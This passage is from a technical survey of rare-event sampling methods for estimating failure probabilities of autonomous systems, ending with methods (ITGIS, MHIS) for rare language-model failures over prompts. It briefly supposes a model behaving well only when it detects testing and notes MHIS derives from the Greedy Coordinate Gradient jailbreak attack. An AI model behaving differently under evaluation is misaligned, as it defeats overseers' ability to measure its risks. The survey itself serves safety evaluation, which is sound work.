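In step 2, the algorithm picks the highest rate for which the ratio $\rho_{k+1}/\rho_k$, averaged over the current samples, is at least $\alpha$. This average is a rough estimate of $Z_{k+1}/Z_k$. Sinha and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3, so $Z_{k+1}$ is about 30 per cent of $Z_k$. Finding the rate requires no new runs, because the scores are already known.

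Here is the ladder for the side-wind example, if the algorithm stops when a third of the samples are failures.

| Rung | Penalty rate | Area $Z_k$ | Samples that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.3 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.027 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 1.48 | 0.0081 | 0.39% |
| 5 | 2.01 | 0.0024 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 2.71 | 0.00073 | 4.3% |
| 7 | 3.87 | 0.00022 | 14% |
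| 8 | 5.70 | 0.000095 | 33% |

The last area times the last share is $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$, the correct answer. In practice the areas are unknown, so the accuracy of the result depends on how well the algorithm estimates the ratio between neighbouring rungs.

### The bridge between two rungs

The rough estimate from step 2 uses samples from the lower rung only. *Bridge sampling* uses both rungs. Charles Bennett introduced it in 1976 for molecular simulation, and Xiao-Li Meng and Wing Hung Wong developed the statistical theory in 1996. It compares each rung with a third density that lies between them, here the geometric mean $\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}\rho_k}$:

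$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{k-1}\!\left[\sqrt{\rho_k(X)/\rho_{k-1}(X)}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{k}\!\left[\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}(X)/\rho_k(X)}\right]}.$$

The top average equals the area under the bridge divided by $Z_{k-1}$, and the bottom one equals the same area divided by $Z_k$, so the unknown area cancels in the ratio.

The precision depends on how much the two rungs overlap. The *Bhattacharyya coefficient* $G$ measures this overlap as the area under the geometric mean of the two densities, each rescaled to an area of one. It is 1 for identical densities and 0 for densities that never overlap. With $N$ independent samples from each rung, both averages have a relative variance of $(1/G^2 - 1)/N$, so the relative variance of their ratio is twice that.

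Bridging greatly reduces the variance when the overlap is poor. For two bell curves of width 1 whose centres are 4 apart, the estimated ratio of their areas has a relative variance of about $8.9\text{ million}/N$ with importance sampling from one of them, and $107/N$ with bridging.

If full ratios are averaged instead of their square roots, a few samples with enormous weights can dominate the result, as happened in the attempt to undo the penalty on a single chain. Okada (2026), in *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing–Good Identities for Bayes Factors*, proves that the square root is the only power that guarantees a finite variance on both sides for every pair of densities that are positive in the same places.

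### Warping the samples

Adding rungs would make neighbouring rungs overlap more, but it would also require more runs. At each rung, neural bridge sampling instead trains a *normalizing flow*, an invertible neural network that reshapes the samples to resemble draws from a standard normal distribution. Neighbouring rungs then overlap much more because their reshaped samples have nearly the same distribution.

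A flow also stretches and squeezes space, so the bridge formula has to include its Jacobian determinant. But the network is designed to make this determinant easy to compute, and it doesn't involve the Hessian of the simulator's score.

HMC also runs in the warped space. A chain has to take tiny steps through a long, thin, curved failure region but can take long ones through a round region. The accept-or-reject step still uses the true density, so a badly trained flow slows the chain but doesn't change the distribution it samples from.

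Training the flow takes no simulator runs because the samples already exist, but the warped bridge needs $2N$ extra runs per rung because carrying a sample from one rung's flow to the other's produces a new input. The method takes $N(1+KT)$ runs without warping and $N(1+KT)+2KN$ with it. Sinha and colleagues used $T=10$ HMC steps per rung without warping and $T=8$ with it, which makes the two totals equal.

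### The error bound and the efficiency gain

Suppose that $1/G^2$ is at most $D$ for every pair of neighbouring rungs, and that the algorithm stops when at least a third of the samples are failures. Then for large $N$ and well-mixed chains,

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\hat p}{p} - 1\right)^{2}\right] \le \frac{2KD}{N}.$$

The bound adds up three sources of error. Each ratio contributes at most $2(D-1)/N$. Neighbouring ratios share the samples of the rung between them, which adds at most $2/N$ for each of the $K-1$ shared rungs. The final count of failures adds at most another $2/N$.

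For the side-wind ladder with 1,000 samples, $D$ is 1.22 and the bound allows an error of 14 per cent. The exact formula behind the bound gives about 7 per cent. The ladder takes 81,000 runs with ten HMC steps per rung, while naive Monte Carlo would need about 6.8 million, or 84 times as many. If computing a gradient doubles the work per run, the advantage falls to a factor of about 42.

The number of rungs grows in proportion to $-\log p$. Both the squared error and the number of runs grow with the number of rungs, so their product grows as $(\log p)^2$. For naive Monte Carlo the same product grows as $1/p$, so the gain in efficiency is of order

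$$\frac{1}{p\,(\log p)^2}.$$

Ideal multilevel splitting also needs a number of runs that grows as $(\log p)^2$, so this rate is no reason to prefer gradients to splitting. Gradients can only have an advantage through better mixing or smaller constants, and the theorem assumes perfect mixing. The warped version also assumes that training finds the best flow, which Sinha and colleagues acknowledge is hard to guarantee for a deep network.

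A NeurIPS referee for *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) raised a more basic objection. The penalty has a sharp corner at the threshold, and the referee argued that this breaks the smoothness and reversibility that HMC requires, adding "Please don't deploy this algorithm on any safety critical procedures." Sinha and colleagues reply in an appendix that a chain has zero probability of landing exactly on the corner, and that the accept-or-reject step keeps the target correct. The reply seems right, because a simulated HMC path returns through the same points when its momentum is reversed, even if the slope jumps along the way. A corner can cause more rejections, but it doesn't bias the samples in the long run.

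### Six tests against splitting and naive Monte Carlo

Sinha and colleagues compared four methods on six problems, with ten trials of each. For each problem, they gave every method the same number of runs, between 71,000 and 111,000. The table gives the relative mean-square error, the average of $(\hat p/p - 1)^2$. A value of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10 per cent, and a method that always returned zero would score 1.

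| Problem | Inputs | Failure probability | Naive Monte Carlo | Splitting | Bridge, no warping | Neural bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two corners (synthetic) | 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Rocket 1 | 100 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Rocket 2 | 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
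| AttentionAgentRacer | 24 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| WorldModelRacer | 24 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

The warped method had the lowest error on every problem. Without warping, the bridge method had lower error than splitting on four problems and higher error on two, so gradients and smooth penalties were not reliably better than hard levels. Most of the improvement came with warping. Sinha and colleagues did not test a warped method without gradients, so we can't tell how much of that improvement depends on gradients.

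In MountainCar, a small neural network drives an underpowered car up a hill. Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues had proved that the network always earns a reward above 90 when the car starts at rest anywhere in a certain stretch of road. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a slight random starting speed, with a variance of $10^{-4}$, and counted a reward of 90 or less as a failure. The proof doesn't cover these moving starts, and about one in 62,000 of them fails.

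Splitting and the unwarped bridge did worse than naive Monte Carlo on this problem, even though it has only two inputs. The failures form a very thin, irregular region, and Sinha and colleagues attribute the result to poor mixing. An excellent theoretical rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will outperform random testing.

Naive Monte Carlo's measured error was probably low by chance, however. Its 101,000 runs should produce about 1.6 failures per trial, which implies an average relative mean-square error of about 0.62, and ten trials are too few to measure that average well. It is safer to conclude that splitting and the unwarped bridge gained little or nothing over random testing. The warped method's 0.09 is much better than either 0.24 or 0.62, but it still means a typical error of about 30 per cent.

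Two simulated rockets must land on a pad with a radius of 15 metres, and the 100 inputs describe gusts of wind over 20 seconds. Rocket 1's booster thrusters have 15 per cent of the main engine's thrust, and Rocket 2's have 10 per cent. Both rockets follow a conventional control rule rather than a learned one.

The design target was a failure rate below $10^{-5}$. Naive Monte Carlo could show that Rocket 2 missed this target, but only neural bridge sampling could show with confidence that Rocket 1 missed it too. To meet it, the engineers would need a larger pad or a better rocket. The sampled failures mostly involved gusts at high and medium altitude. Rocket 2 failed about ten times as often as Rocket 1, but its failures were less varied.

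Two neural-network agents drive a car around random tracks using only images. AttentionAgentRacer picks out the most important patches of each image, while WorldModelRacer compresses the image and predicts what will happen next. Their average rewards were almost identical, at 903 (standard deviation 49) for AttentionAgentRacer and 899 (standard deviation 46) for WorldModelRacer. A reward of 150 or less counted as a failure.

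By this measure, AttentionAgentRacer failed about 2.6 times as often as WorldModelRacer. Sinha and colleagues also looked for groups among the failures, using a looser threshold of 225, and found two for AttentionAgentRacer and one for WorldModelRacer. The average and spread of the rewards don't reveal either difference. If rewards followed a bell curve, a score of 150 would be about 15 standard deviations below the mean, with a probability under $10^{-50}$ for either agent. Choosing the safer agent therefore requires measuring the failures directly.

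The racing simulator renders images, so it could not easily provide gradients. Sinha and colleagues instead fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates smoothly between known scores, to recent runs and used its gradients. Bridge sampling without warping used the same kind of gradients and barely improved on splitting.

The accuracy figures for the racing agents are weaker evidence than the others. One simulation could take a minute, so the reference values come from 2 million random runs, which contained only about 50 failures for one agent and 19 for the other. These counts are enough to show that AttentionAgentRacer is worse, but they leave errors of roughly 14 and 23 per cent in the reference values. Sinha and colleagues therefore reported only the variance of the estimates, not their bias, so a method that gave the same wrong answer every time would score zero in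 the last two rows.

The NeurIPS referee also doubted whether 50 million random runs were enough for the reference values of the other simulators. They were enough for MountainCar and the rockets, because the runs for each simulator contained at least 800 failures, which kept the errors below 4 per cent.

### What came after

The parts of neural bridge sampling have had more influence than the whole. Tit and colleagues' method for image classifiers uses the same kind of exponential penalty and HMC moves but no flow. Eshra and Papakonstantinou cite neural bridge sampling but replace the ladder with a single softened target. They sample it with a Markov chain, fit a simple density to the samples, and draw from that density to estimate the target's normalising constant by importance sampling. This saves the computation that intermediate rungs require, but the chain has to reach the failures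 without them.

*Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* (Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub, 2023) returns to the original idea of pushing samples and tracks the distortion. A small group of samples, usually 20, supplies the gradients, and all the others move along a smooth weighted average of them. The distortion then depends on the smooth weights and not on how each sample's own gradient changes, so computing it doesn't require the Hessian of the score.

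On a test with 100 inputs and the same failure probability as the side-wind example, the method had an error of 8 per cent with 1,000 ordinary runs and 72 gradients. Subset simulation with HMC had an error of 21 per cent with 4,600 runs and 4,600 gradients. But in this test the score has the same slope everywhere, so all the samples shift together and there is no distortion to track. The method then amounts to moving the bell curve to the threshold, and doing that directly gives an error of about 7 per cent with 1,000 draws.

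A second test, with a curved failure boundary, is more convincing. The errors were between 14 and 20 per cent with at most about 1,350 runs and gradients in total, compared with 31 per cent for HMC subset simulation with almost 20,000 runs. However, Ehre and colleagues excluded trials whose estimated error was above 50 per cent, which were fewer than one in twenty. Samples that move this way can collapse into a single failure mode, so the excluded trials may include the failures of the method that a tester should worry about. They also tested only mathematical functions and engineering models, not learned systems.

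Sinha and colleagues' bound for bridge sampling holds only for large $N$ and doesn't specify how large. *Overlap, Not Moments* (Micaletto, 2026) covers a more precise bridge than the square root, and its guarantees hold for any number of samples. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the overlap between the two densities, and no method of analysis can improve on this in the worst case. When the samples come from a Markov chain, the number needed also grows in proportion to the chain's mixing time, which is how long it takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. In a ladder like the one above, a flow that improves both overlap and mixing therefore reduces the number of runs needed in two ways.

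Sinha and colleagues noted that their trained flows could serve as importance-sampling proposals, and other researchers have since used flows this way. *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* (2023) trains them on a series of nested events that lead up to the failure, and *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several flows in one proposal.

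## Can a sampler learn where failures lie?

The failure distribution is the ideal proposal for importance sampling, but drawing from it directly requires knowing which inputs fail. A simpler distribution can still work very well. In the side-wind example, 1,000 draws from the bell curve centred at 4 give a relative error of about 7 per cent. Naive Monte Carlo would need about seven million runs to match that.

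That proposal was easy to choose because we knew the system fails above 4. With a real system, the tester has to learn the proposal from the runs.

### Fitting a proposal in rounds

The *cross-entropy method*, which Reuven Rubinstein developed for rare events in networks and queues, picks the proposal from a family of simple distributions $q_\theta$, such as bell curves with different centres. It looks for the one closest to the failure distribution $f^*$ in *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

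$$D(f^* \,\|\, q_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{f^*}\!\left[\log \frac{f^*(X)}{q_\theta(X)}\right].$$

Only $q_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, so the closest proposal is the one that gives failures the highest average log density. If the proposal is a bell curve of fixed width, its best centre is the average failure. At first there are no failures to average, so the method moves the proposal toward them in rounds.

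1. Draw inputs from the current proposal, starting with the input distribution, and run the system on each.
2. Set a temporary threshold that a fixed share of the draws exceeds, often a tenth, but never set it beyond the real threshold.
3. Give each draw above the temporary threshold its importance weight, and fit the next proposal to the weighted draws.
4. Repeat until the temporary threshold equals the real one. Then draw a fresh sample from the last proposal and use it to estimate $p$.

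In the side-wind example, the temporary thresholds are 1.28, 3.04 and 4, and the centre of the proposal moves from 0 to 1.76, then 3.32, then 4.23. With 1,000 draws in each of the three rounds and 1,000 more for the estimate, the method uses 4,000 runs, and the estimate has an error of about 7 per cent.

Fitting the width as well would give the estimate infinite variance. The best-fitting bell curve has a standard deviation of only 0.22, so its upper tail falls off much faster than the input distribution's, and the weights grow without limit.

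*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to a neural network that drives a car on a simulated highway. Each run's score was its shortest time to collision. The other drivers were also neural networks, trained to imitate people in traffic videos from the US Department of Transportation. O'Kelly and colleagues fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the weights of several such networks so that they could draw new drivers for each run. The proposal could change the drivers' behaviour as well as the vehicles' starting positions and speeds.

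The method estimates a failure probability, and it produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as naive Monte Carlo, with larger gains for rarer events. This improvement is useful but modest, because at a failure probability of one in a million, a 20-fold reduction would still leave about five million runs for 10 per cent precision. If the weights are very unequal, the gain in precision is also smaller than the gain in the number of events. O'Kelly and colleagues also report a speed-up over road testing of 10 to 300 times the number of processors, but much of that comes from running simulations faster than real time.

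A single bell curve can also be a poor proposal when there are several failure modes. Suppose the side-wind system fails below −4 too. A curve of fixed width can cover only one side well. If the width can vary, the best fit is a very wide curve centred on 0, which works well enough with one input, with an error of about 13 per cent from 1,000 draws. With many inputs, however, a badly matched proposal can greatly increase the number of runs needed. Needlessly shifting each of 92 normal inputs by a tenth of a standard deviation multiplies that number by about 2.5, and shifting each by half a standard deviation multiplies it by about ten billion.

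### Proposals that react to the run

When a run unfolds over time, the proposal can choose each disturbance in response to what has happened so far. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* introduces a method of this kind, called SPAIS. A neural network takes the current state $s_t$, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, and outputs the centre and spread of a normal distribution for the next disturbance $x_t$. The importance weight of the whole run is

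$$w = \frac{d(x_1 \mid s_1)}{q_\theta(x_1 \mid s_1)} \times \frac{d(x_2 \mid s_2)}{q_\theta(x_2 \mid s_2)} \times \cdots,$$

with one factor for each time step, where $d$ is the original distribution of the disturbance. The probabilities of the system's own responses appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. A language model's answer has the same step-by-step structure, with tokens in place of disturbances.

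A proposal that depends on the state can cover two failure modes much more easily. A pendulum can fall to the left or the right, and a proposal that doesn't depend on its angle has to favour one side or push both ways at random. SPAIS can learn a single rule for both sides, which is to push the pendulum further in the direction it already leans.

The network needs failures to train on, but it must be trained to find them. SPAIS addresses this problem with MCMC. It maintains a set of runs and, in each round, generates an equal number of new ones from the current proposal. Each new run replaces an old one with probability $\min(1, \tilde w'/\tilde w)$, where $\tilde w$ is the importance weight multiplied by a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the failure threshold. This curve allows a safe run that comes close to failing to replace one that doesn't. The network then trains on the updated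 set. SPAIS also uses all the runs, old and new, to estimate $p$ by importance sampling.

The experiments gave each method 50,000 runs per trial and averaged the absolute relative error over ten trials. PG-AIS is an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to learn a proposal.

| System | Random inputs | Failure probability | Naive Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | PG-AIS | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
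| Pendulum | 20 | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car and pedestrian | 500 | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 1,200 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method sampled falls to only one side. Its estimates averaged 54 per cent below the true value, about what one would expect from missing half the failures. They varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials, so repeating the test would not have revealed the error.

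SPAIS was more accurate on all four systems, even with 1,200 inputs. On the F-16, it learned to distort the reading of the aircraft's roll angle just before the autopilot pulled up, which delayed the manoeuvre. Its 6 per cent error on the pendulum is about as small as this experiment could measure. The reference value comes from ten million random runs with only about 196 failures, so it has an error of about 7 per cent itself. The tests are weaker evidence about learned systems, because the pendulum and the car follow fixed rules and the collision-avoidance test assumes perfect detection of the other aircraft.

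### Learning a map of the failures

If a system has only a few inputs, a tester can learn which inputs fail and calculate the probability from that map. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* fits a Gaussian process, the kind of interpolating model that supplied gradients for the racing simulator, to the results of past runs. The model predicts the chance of failure at every input. Each round then runs the system at three new points:

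- the point where the model's prediction is most uncertain
- a point on the predicted boundary between safe inputs and failures
- a random point from the predicted failure region, drawn in proportion to the input density

The first two choices favour likely inputs early on and gradually drop that preference, so the search eventually reaches unlikely regions. To estimate $p$, the method lays a grid of 250,000 points over the two inputs and adds up the input density wherever the model predicts a failure, without running the system again. The method also works when a run returns only "failed" or "passed", whereas the cross-entropy method needs a graded score.

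Exploration was the most important of the three choices. In a test with two separate square failure regions and 90 runs, the full method had an error of 3.6 per cent and exploration alone had 4.4 per cent. Sampling only the predicted failure region gave an error of 22 per cent. Refining only the boundary gave 94 per cent, because it concentrated on the failures it had already found.

The main application was a neural network that detects runways in camera images, as part of an automatic landing system for a cargo aircraft. A flight simulator produced the images from two inputs, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. A failure was a missed runway. The method found 571 failures in 999 runs, while naive Monte Carlo would have found about six in as many runs. It estimated a failure probability of $5.8 \times 10^{-3}$, and the estimate settled after just over 400 runs. The developers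 used the method to supplement their work on certification with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

A failure probability of about 0.6 per cent is not very low, though. Naive Monte Carlo could measure it to within 10 per cent of its value in about 17,000 runs, but the paper gives no such measurement for the runway detector. The paper's own estimate is also computed from the map rather than the detector itself, so it leaves out any small failure region that the map misses, and a finer grid won't help. The method is hard to scale because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs.

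### Generating failures with diffusion models

A *diffusion model* is a neural network that learns to remove noise from examples in small steps. After training, it can turn pure noise into new examples. Diffusion models can represent much more complicated distributions than a bell curve, which makes them attractive for modeling failures that involve many inputs and several modes.

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* trains a diffusion model using a procedure called DiFS. DiFS first runs the system on ordinary random disturbances and trains the model on those disturbances and their scores. In each later round, it uses the model to generate disturbances meant to score between the current threshold and failure, then runs the system to find their true scores. It tightens the threshold so that a fixed share of the new samples, usually the least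 safe half, lies beyond it. It then retrains the model on all the samples collected so far that are unsafe enough, and repeats these rounds until the threshold reaches failure.

The five test problems had between 2 and 1,200 inputs. In one, a lunar lander misses its pad about once in 1.8 million landings. The reference sample for this problem took two billion random runs and 520 days of computing time, while DiFS was limited to 100,000 runs. Across the tests, DiFS matched the reference failures better than both adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning, and a cross-entropy method with two bell curves.

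DiFS produces failures but doesn't estimate the failure probability. An importance-sampling estimate would need the model's density at each sample, which DiFS doesn't compute. Unlike the cross-entropy method, DiFS also doesn't use importance weights to correct its training data. Running the simulator corrects each generated sample's score, but not how often the model generates similar samples. The mix of failures may therefore drift away from the failure distribution, and measuring this drift requires a comparison with real failures.

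Wang and colleagues made such a comparison for their intersection, extending DiFS to random starting positions and testing it against a cross-entropy method that uses a single bell curve. They used about a thousand or more Monte Carlo collisions from each branch as the reference. *Density* measures how closely the generated failures cluster around real ones, and can exceed 1. *Coverage* is the share of real failures that have a generated one nearby.

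| Second car from | Runs that failed: diffusion | Cross-entropy | Density: diffusion | Cross-entropy | Coverage: diffusion | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 21.34% | 0% | 0.90 | – | 0.80 | – |
| North | 0.48% | 1.30% | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 1.60% | 1.38% | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The diffusion model had better density and coverage wherever both methods found failures. When the second car came from the east, for example, its density was 0.89, against 0.64 for the cross-entropy method, which generated too many collisions of rare kinds. When the second car came from the north, the cross-entropy method produced more collisions per run, but it overused one uncommon kind and covered only about half of the real failures. The diffusion model also missed some real failures. Its coverage was lowest when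 the second car came from the west, where it missed more than half of them.

Whether the model is worth training depends on how rare the failures are. It raised the failure rate about 150,000-fold from the south but only about sixfold from the north, where training took 90 hours on one graphics card. The northern runs were 0.3 per cent of the three-week Monte Carlo computation, so they probably took only a couple of hours on the cluster. The cluster had far more computing power than one card, but random testing may still be the better choice for a failure that occurs as often as once in 1,300 runs. The car's rule for choosing its speed is also far simpler than a commercial truck planner, on which researchers have tried failure sampling too.

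### Steering a model that is already trained

Retraining in every round takes a lot of computing. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, train a diffusion model only once and then steer it with a learned score $S$. The model learns the density $p_0$ of inputs together with the trajectories they produce. *Exponential tilting* multiplies this density by a factor that grows with the score:

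$$p_\beta(z) \propto p_0(z)\,e^{\beta S(z)}.$$

In the side-wind example, with the wind as the score and $\beta = 4$, tilting moves the centre of the standard bell curve from 0 to 4. Khandait and colleagues prove that, of all distributions whose average score is at least as high as the tilted one's, the tilted one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Tilting raises the share of failures exactly when the average of $e^{\beta S}$ is higher among failures than among safe runs. If every failure scores at least $m$ higher than every safe run, the share of failures is at least

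$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-\beta m}}.$$

For $p = 10^{-6}$ and $m = 1$, setting $\beta$ to 14 guarantees that more than half the samples fail. But if the score does not account for a failure mode, tilting can make that mode rarer in the samples. For example, if the side-wind system also fails when the wind is below −4 but the score still rises with the wind, tilting by 4 cuts the chance of sampling that second mode from $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$ to about $6 \times 10^{-16}$.

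DiffTilt uses the gradient of the learned score to adjust each denoising step. It generates several candidates, runs the simulator on one of them, and retrains the score on the result. Because the simulator checks the chosen input, an inaccurate diffusion model can waste simulator runs but can't produce a false failure.

The experiments compared DiffTilt with FReaK, which fits a linear approximation to the system and searches that approximation for a violation. Each method made ten attempts to violate each safety requirement.

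On an automatic transmission, FReaK succeeded in every attempt on all ten requirements, while DiffTilt never succeeded on three of them. Two of those three concern gear changes, where many different inputs get the same score, so the gradient gives no guidance. On a line of five cars following one another, DiffTilt found a violation of a minimum-distance requirement in every attempt, with 10 to 18 runs on average, compared with 110 for FReaK. On six tractor-trailer tasks, DiffTilt always succeeded, while FReaK succeeded in one to ten of ten attempts, depending on the task. DiffTilt used a more detailed cost function on these tasks, which FReaK can't use. A "violation" here meant that the vehicle reached its goal, so these weren't failures in the ordinary sense.

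The run counts leave out the 4,000 trajectories used to train DiffTilt's diffusion model. FReaK needed about 350 runs for all six requirements on the line of cars. If the training trajectories came from the same simulator, DiffTilt used more than ten times as many runs overall as FReaK, although a tester could reuse its model for further requirements.

Khandait and colleagues also argue that tilting inputs and trajectories together works better than choosing an input and then simulating it, because a failure may need both a rare input and a rare response. This holds only if the response is random, since they show that for a deterministic simulator, tilting both is equivalent to tilting the inputs alone. They report no failure probabilities, so DiffTilt is for now only a method for finding failures, although it is based on the theory of importance sampling.

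### Searching for the likeliest failure

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure instead of learning a distribution. An agent controls the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors, and earns a reward for causing a failure. At each step, its reward also includes the log probability of the disturbance it chose. These log probabilities add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so the agent does best by finding the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. Engineers have used AST to test aircraft collision avoidance, driving and flight-management systems.

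Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, explain the method's main limits. With enough training, it can settle on a single failure mode, so that the best failures it finds are all slight variations on one another. It also can't give a failure probability. It gives the density of each failure it finds, but a very small density is easy to mistake for evidence that the failure is rare. With 92 standard normal inputs, even a run with no sensor error has a density of about $10^{-37}$.

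They address both problems by learning a *failure policy*, which chooses a disturbance for any state the system might be in. Different starting states can then lead to different failure modes. At each step, the sampler usually adds the policy's disturbance to a random one, but 5 per cent of the time it uses the random one alone. Importance weights turn the results into a failure probability.

Lipkis and Agogino tested this on an aircraft that drifts in gusts as it approaches a runway and can miss it on either side. The true failure probability is $4.02 \times 10^{-13}$. After 25,000 training episodes and ten million sampled ones, the estimate was $3.25 \times 10^{-13}$, with a standard error of $1.38 \times 10^{-13}$. This is impressive for such a rare event, but the aircraft does not steer, so the problem is about as simple as this kind can be. The 5 per cent mixture keeps the weight for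 each step below 20, but over ten steps the limit is $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion. They also found that an undertrained policy consistently gives estimates that are too low.

In 2025, Lipkis and Agogino replaced the importance weights with MCMC, but they object to using MCMC to discover failures. They think it depends too heavily on its starting point, because a chain that starts far from the likely failures may take a very long time to reach them or never reach them. They therefore train a failure policy first and start the chain from a failure that the policy finds.

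A softened target partly answers this objection, because it guides the chain through safe inputs. But it needs a score that rises steadily on the way to failure, whereas reinforcement learning can sometimes find a route to failure even if the score gets worse for a while.

The chain supplies failures, and a second set of chains supplies the probability. If $d(x)$ is the distance to failure and $\mathbb{E}_\lambda$ is the average over the input distribution with an exponential penalty of rate $\lambda$, then

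$$\ln p = -\int_0^\infty \mathbb{E}_\lambda[d(X)]\,d\lambda.$$

Each chain measures the average distance at one penalty rate, and the estimate combines these averages. This method, called *path sampling*, works with the logarithm of $p$ throughout, so the error estimate is usable even when $p$ is very small.

For a drone that drifts randomly in altitude, the estimated failure probability was $8.6 \times 10^{-12}$ after 100,000 training episodes and ten million runs. The true probability was $9.9 \times 10^{-12}$. The standard error corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in either direction, so the close match was partly luck. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates averaged about 0.7 standard errors too high, a bias that Lipkis and Agogino have not explained. It may arise partly because every chain starts at a failure, even when the penalty is so weak that the chain's samples should mostly be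 safe.

The second example contains a realistic bug. A multirotor aircraft has to hover at the centre of a square, but a sign error stops its controller from making corrections in four diagonal corridors. Ten million random runs produced no failures. The failure policy found the corridors in about 10,000 training episodes, and the chain then generated many more failures, starting from those the policy had found. The policy had used the corridors unevenly, and the chain's samples still partly reflected this, so they could not yet be used to estimate how often the aircraft would leave through each one.

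## How often does a language model fail across many inputs?

Most of the samplers described so far vary numbers, such as the strength of a gust of wind or the size of a sensor error, and can make each change arbitrarily small. This isn't possible with a prompt, because it is a sequence of discrete tokens. Wu and Hilton defined a small, exact version of the problem of rare failures over prompts, which Parulekar and Liu later used to test their own method.

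### A deliberately simple failure

Wu and Hilton counted a prompt as a failure if the model's top-ranked next token was a chosen rare token. They drew prompts from eight distributions, including random English words, random Spanish tokens and random fragments of Python code. Each prompt had between 21 and 34 tokens, drawn independently of one another.

These simplifications make the problem easier to study. When tokens are independent, the probability of a prompt is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so importance weights are easy to compute. A single run of the model shows whether a prompt is a failure, without a judge. The models are also small enough to run billions of times to obtain reference values.

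This is very different from a harmful answer. As Wu and Hilton acknowledge, a developer worried about one token could filter it out. The answers that matter are long and can be worded in many ways, and real prompts are not strings of unrelated words. The definition of failure could be broadened, for example to include any case where a second model finds a bug in the first model's code, but the second model's mistakes would then affect the count.

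Such small probabilities matter partly because a model might behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour under a distribution wide enough to give some probability, however tiny, to any input the model could receive in use.

### Two searches over tokens

*Independent token gradient importance sampling* (ITGIS) changes the probability of each token separately. If $f_i(x_i)$ is the original probability of token $x_i$ at position $i$, the proposal is

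$$q_i(x_i) \propto f_i(x_i)\,e^{s_i(x_i)/T},$$

where $s_i(x_i)$ estimates how much the token raises the target's logit and the temperature $T$ controls the strength of the change. This is exponential tilting, applied to one position at a time. At $T=1$, a token that raises the logit by 2 becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to a token that has no effect.

The estimates $s_i$ come from gradients. The model's input at each position is a list of 48,262 numbers, one for each token in its vocabulary, with a 1 for the token present and 0 for the rest. The gradient with respect to these numbers approximates the effect of every possible replacement at once. The method needs the average gradient over prompts from $q$, but $q$ depends on that average, so it improves both together:

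1. Start with every $s_i$ at zero, which makes $q$ the original distribution.
2. Draw 256 prompts from $q$, run the model on them and compute the gradients.
3. Use the batch to compute one importance-sampling estimate of the probability.
4. Update $s_i$ with a moving average of the gradients that favours recent batches.
5. Repeat from step 2 for 256 batches, then average their estimates.

ITGIS has trouble when the output depends on a combination of tokens. Suppose the model outputs the target token only if the last two input tokens are identical. Because ITGIS samples each position independently, it can make matching pairs common only by concentrating on a few tokens and rarely sampling the other matching pairs.

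*Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling* (MHIS) can represent combinations, because it tilts the whole prompt by the target's actual logit $M_t(x)$:

$$q(x) \propto f(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}.$$

It samples this density with MCMC. Each step picks a random position, uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects it after correcting for the probability of proposing the reverse move, as MALA does. The proposal is adapted from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that searches for prompts that break a model's safety training. Each of the 32 chains discards its first 1,024 steps and keeps the next 2,048.

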